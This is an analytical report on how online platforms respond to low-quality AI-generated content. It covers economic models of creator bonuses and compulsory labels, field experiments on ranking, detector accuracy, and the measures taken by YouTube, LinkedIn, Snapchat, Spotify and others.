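In the model by Chen and colleagues, an advertising-funded platform that can observe quality gives no audience to creators below a certain ability and a substantial audience to those just above it. Suppose all viewers are alike, each loses 0.5 by watching, and a creator of ability θ who reaches a share X of them makes a video worth θ√X to each. The total benefit is X(θ√X − 0.5). At full reach this is positive only if θ exceeds 0.5, and a smaller audience would make the video worse. The total benefit is therefore greatest when a creator of ability 0.51 reaches everyone and a creator of ability 0.49 reaches nobody.

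If the platform also knows how much each viewer values quality, it chooses the same content as a planner who cares only about viewers, but it takes the whole benefit by showing more advertisements. Without that knowledge, its choices can differ from the planner's. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on paying creators and less on showing their work to uninterested viewers, so recommendations become more relevant. These results are theoretical, and they avoid the problem of how hard quality is to fake by assuming that quality is visible.

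Field experiments suggest that some quality signals reduce use of a platform at first but increase it over time. YouTube reduced the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, and watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality signals for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

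Giving up engagement prediction has greater drawbacks. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the ordinary feeds already included quality signals. A chronological feed also rewards frequent posting, which generators make easier.

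Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. If YouTube had judged its change on the first three weeks of watch time, it would have gone back to promoting tabloid videos.

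## Changing payments, labels and user controls

A platform can make low-quality generated content less rewarding without changing its ranking formula. It can change what creators earn, what viewers know about an item's origin, or what users can switch off. Most of these measures require the platform to recognise generated content, but one payment proposal does not.

### A bonus for items that earn enough

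Chaimanowong proposes that a platform pay a fixed bonus for every item whose ordinary earnings reach a threshold, regardless of how its creator made it. In the niche model, items earn more when few others serve the same viewers, so high earnings are a sign of a neglected niche. Most generated items end up in crowded niches and earn too little to qualify.

In the example with dog pictures, suppose each picture brings in $1 when content matches demand. The platform keeps $0.85, the creator gets $0.15, and drawing a picture by hand also costs $0.15. Half the viewers want Shiba Inus, but only 10% of generated pictures show one. By Chaimanowong's formulas, the most profitable scheme pays a bonus of about $0.09 for each picture that earns its creator at least $0.20. People then draw Shiba Inus by hand until earnings per Shiba Inu picture fall to $0.20. The breed's share of all pictures rises from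 14% to 28%, and the platform's profit rises by 2.5%. About 29% of the bonuses go to generated pictures that happen to show a Shiba Inu.

The bonus is worth less when the generator already serves the niche fairly well:

| Generated pictures showing Shiba Inus | Smallest bonus with any effect | Best bonus | Profit per viewer without bonus | Profit per viewer with best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
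| 10% | Any | $0.09 | $0.783 | $0.803 |
| 15% | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.787 | $0.800 |
| 20% | $0.07 | None | $0.806 | $0.806 |

At 20%, even the best-designed bonus would lower profit to $0.797, so the platform should pay nothing.

These gains depend on an unusually high commission. Chaimanowong puts the typical commission of major platforms at 30% to 45%, but the example uses 85%. If drawing by hand still costs as much as an ordinary picture earns, the bonus is profitable in the formulas for the 10% case only when the commission exceeds about 64%. A platform with a lower commission gets less of the extra revenue but still pays the whole bonus.

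The benefit may be larger over time. In Chaimanowong's ten-period simulation, where the platform kept 90% of revenue, a well-chosen bonus raised total profit by 7.7%, while a more generous one raised it by only 2.1%.

### Oversized bonuses and gaming

If the bonus is too large, creators may keep switching between drawing and using the generator. Suppose the platform raises the bonus to $0.20 and keeps the threshold at $0.20. While a Shiba Inu picture earns $0.20, drawing one pays much better than using the generator, so everyone in the niche starts drawing. The extra pictures push earnings below the threshold and the bonus disappears. Everyone returns to the generator, earnings recover, and the cycle repeats. Chaimanowong proves that no equilibrium exists when the bonus is larger than needed to make the two methods equally profitable.

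Chaimanowong expects this to be a minor problem in practice because real earnings depend partly on luck. As a niche fills up, each creator's chance of reaching the threshold falls gradually, so some people stop drawing before others.

The threshold is meant to keep bonuses away from spam, but the paper doesn't analyse deliberate gaming. An operator whose picture has earned $0.15 could use bots to earn the missing $0.05 and collect the $0.09 bonus. Clickbait that earns enough would also qualify.

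An operator could also generate a hundred pictures and post only the ten or so Shiba Inus, though the model rules this out. If those pictures were as good as handmade ones, they would serve the neglected viewers, and the platform would have little need for a bonus. If they were worse but earned as much, the bonus would reward them anyway.

### Compulsory labels

A platform can also require creators to label generated content themselves. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) compares this rule with detection alone. In the paper's model, a detector judges each item correctly with probability β, and viewers value a labelled item at a fraction f of its quality v. This fraction varies across creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. Under the labelling rule, a creator caught hiding AI use incurs a penalty p, and lost trust reduces the item's value by a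 further factor k.

Before commission and production costs, a generated item is worth:

- with detection alone: βfv + (1 − β)v
- if the creator labels it under the rule: fv
- if the creator hides its origin under the rule: β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v

Suppose v = 1, f = 0.7, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. With detection alone, the item is worth 0.82, because it carries no label 40% of the time. Under the rule, an honest creator gets 0.70, while one who hides gets 0.74 if there is no penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 0.06 for honesty to be the better choice. Even then, the honest creator gets 15% less than under detection alone, because the label now reduces the item's value every time.

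The platform can gain from the rule because it earns a share of what viewers value but none of what creators save on production. With detection alone, some creators use a generator because it is cheap, even though their audiences dislike it. The rule drives many of them back to working by hand. For a generator that halves costs and matches human quality, with the other settings from the paper's main illustration, the formulas show the share of creators using it falling from 60% to 36%, total engagement rising from 0.89 to 0.94, and creators' total profit falling by 11%.

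If generated items are instead twice as good as handmade ones, everyone uses the generator with or without the rule. The rule then lowers engagement from 1.40 to 1.31, because more good items carry a label that puts viewers off. Wu and colleagues prove that compulsory labels benefit the platform only when the quality of generated items and the savings from making them are both moderate. They also prove that the rule lowers creators' total profit.

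### Detectors and provenance marks

A labelling rule needs a detector to catch people who break it. Wu and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which the best detectors were often less than 80% accurate, and their performance varied with language, format and paraphrasing. According to studies that Chaimanowong cites, detectors also do poorly on output from unfamiliar generators and can fail after someone scales or rotates an image.

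LinkedIn claims better results from a system that keeps generic posts out of recommendations. Creative Collaboration's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy* (2026) reports that the system was 94% accurate in early tests, but the company gave no data on false positives. If the system correctly classifies 94% of slop and 94% of other posts, the share of flagged posts that aren't slop depends on how common slop is. That share is about 9% when 40% of all posts are slop, and about 55% when 5% are.

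There is no agreement on which case is closer to the truth. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram classed more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts as fully AI-generated. LinkedIn disputes such estimates, according to *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026). Pangram's figure also measures AI authorship, which does not necessarily make a post slop.

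Wu and colleagues assume that a human creator can clear up a false accusation without losing anything. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who make videos without showing their faces say YouTube's campaign against slop has penalised them too. Even a successful appeal can come too late if a video gets most of its views in the first few days.

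Provenance marks record where an item came from. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the image, sound or text, while a content credential is a record attached to the file. TikTok works with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for such records, and Li and Banks report that TikTok is expanding automatic labels. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and editing can remove some marks. A missing mark is also weak evidence that an item wasn't AI-generated, because not every generator adds one. Marks are therefore more likely to identify honest or careless users than operators who want to avoid a label.

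### YouTube's payment rules

YouTube allows generated videos but doesn't pay for all of them. In July 2026 it named three kinds of content that can make a channel lose its advertising money: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, 2026, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*). The rule applies to channels that upload such videos in bulk. YouTube says it was clarifying existing rules (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*).

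These rules reduce the reward for producing slop without changing what viewers see. They can't deter people who earn money elsewhere, such as Rosabella supplement sellers, who lived on commissions. They may not deter people who depend on advertising either. Suppose a channel costs $50 a month to run, needs four unpaid months to qualify for advertising and then earns $1,000 a month. If YouTube stops the payments after one month, the owner has spent $250 and made $1,000, and can start again. To remove the profit, YouTube would have to act before the first payment or take the money back.

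YouTube has also closed channels, which removes their videos from the pool that the recommender draws on. Constantin reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, equal to about 7% of the views Kapwing counted on slop channels. But those views came before the closures, so they don't show what people watched afterwards. If the recommender sent viewers to similar channels, the amount of slop they saw may have barely changed.

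### Filters, buttons and removals

Other platforms have changed different parts of the loop. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists measures by eight companies as of August 2026, including Pinterest's option to limit AI content and TikTok's wider use of labels. In November 2025, TikTok had also announced a slider that lets users see more or less generated content.

| Measure | Part of the loop it changes | Reported effect |
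|---|---|---|
| YouTube's payment rules | What creators gain by producing | None |
| TikTok's labels and slider | What users know and see | None |
| Pinterest's filters | What users see | None |
| LinkedIn's report button | What users see and what the system learns | 40% fewer views of posts that LinkedIn classes as slop |
| Spotify's removals | Which items are available | 75 million tracks removed |
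| Deezer's exclusion of generated tracks | Which items the recommender can promote | Generated tracks get 1–3% of streams, with no comparison group |
| Snapchat's exclusion of generated videos | Which items the recommender can promote | None |

**Filters.** An optional filter can help the people who use it while doing little to discourage production. Suppose 10% of users block generated videos, and a video that would have had 100,000 views gets 90,000. At $1 per thousand views, a creator who spent $1 making it still makes $89 in profit. Filters also depend on correct labels. Egbon (2026), in *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms*, reported in November that some sites offered filtering tools, while avoiding slop on others took dedicated effort.

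In July 2026 LinkedIn began letting users report that a post or comment "seems like AI slop". According to TweakTown's *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' report button for AI-generated posts*, reporting a post hides it from that user, privately alerts its author and helps train LinkedIn's models. LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", Social Media Today reported.

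More than a million people used the button in its first two weeks. Rogelberg reports that users viewed what LinkedIn classed as slop 40% less often than a few weeks earlier. This is the clearest effect any of these companies has reported, but it doesn't show how much the button contributed, because LinkedIn was also improving its detection and had no comparison group.

The measure also depends on LinkedIn's classifier. If the classifier had recognised 80% of slop before the change and 48% afterwards, the reported number would have fallen by 40% even if people saw as much slop as before. Authors have a reason to evade the classifier, and the private alerts could help them by showing which posts looked generated. An author could respond to an alert by writing something better or by asking a generator for a less obvious style. Competitors could also use the button to report good posts, as some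 users already do with other kinds of report.

**Removals from music services.** The 75 million tracks Spotify removed over 12 months included bulk uploads and duplicate songs, according to Rogelberg, so the figure is not a count of generated tracks. Removal stops tracks from earning royalties. Under Deezer's exclusion rule, listeners can still find generated tracks, but operators lose the free promotion that makes mass uploading worthwhile. Uploads to Deezer have kept growing, but this doesn't show that the rule failed, because operators may make their money on other services and upload the same tracks everywhere.

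Snapchat has stopped recommending wholly generated videos on Spotlight, its short-video feed, to people who don't follow the creator. The rule applies even if the creator discloses the use of AI, according to Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight*. This gives creators a strong reason to hide their use of AI. In the labelling example, suppose an item gets all its value from recommendations, so that disclosing AI use makes it worth nothing (f = 0). The penalty for hiding AI use would then have to exceed 0.67 for disclosure to be the better choice, compared with 0.06 before.

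By contrast, Snapchat deleted several quality requirements from its monetisation policy in April 2026, according to *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* (Duong, 2026). For example, a face no longer has to be clearly visible throughout a video.

### Platforms that supply the generators

Many of the companies that restrict slop also offer tools that can make it. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a top priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority* reports that the same plans included a tool for generating Shorts with a creator's own likeness and tests of games and music made from text prompts. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of generated videos.

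This gives the companies a conflict of interest. A strict rule could discourage people from using a tool that the platform has paid to develop, and a lenient one could drive away viewers. Snapchat's exclusion, for example, doesn't apply to videos enhanced with its own AI tools, which remain eligible for recommendation with a label, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. Enhancing a real video may well involve more human work than generating one, but that would also be true with a competitor's tool.

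Some companies have withdrawn AI tools. LinkedIn removed a feature that rewrote users' posts with AI and replaced it with a proofreader. Instagram removed an option that let people generate images of other users by mentioning their profiles. Hutchinson concludes that platforms overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI. Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing generated videos, is mixed evidence for this. Newton (2025) reports in *How platforms are handling the slop backlash* that it was the most downloaded free app in the US App Store two weeks after its release. Li and Banks describe it as defunct by the following year. The downloads show that many people were curious, but not that they wanted a permanent feed of such videos.

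Companies reply that they judge content by how users respond to it, not by its origin. According to Li and Banks, Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, has said that its algorithm treats slop the same as human-made content. If people like and share generated posts, they see more of them. C21Media's *YouTube CEO Neal Mohan admits rise of ‘AI slop’* reports a similar view from Mohan, who wrote that YouTube has learned not to impose "any preconceived notions" on creators.

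A good argument for this position is that a rule based on origin would penalize Garilao's kitten stories along with the fake doctors, and would spare human-made clickbait. Chaimanowong's bonus also ignores origin. But a user who watches a strange video to the end may be enjoying it, checking whether it is real, or waiting for a promised ending that never comes. A platform that counts all three as approval will reward creators who prompt any of them. Li and Banks add that bots can fake approval, while users who dislike slop may struggle to make their dislike count. Asking viewers directly would address part of this problem, and Constantin reports that YouTube is testing surveys to identify slop.
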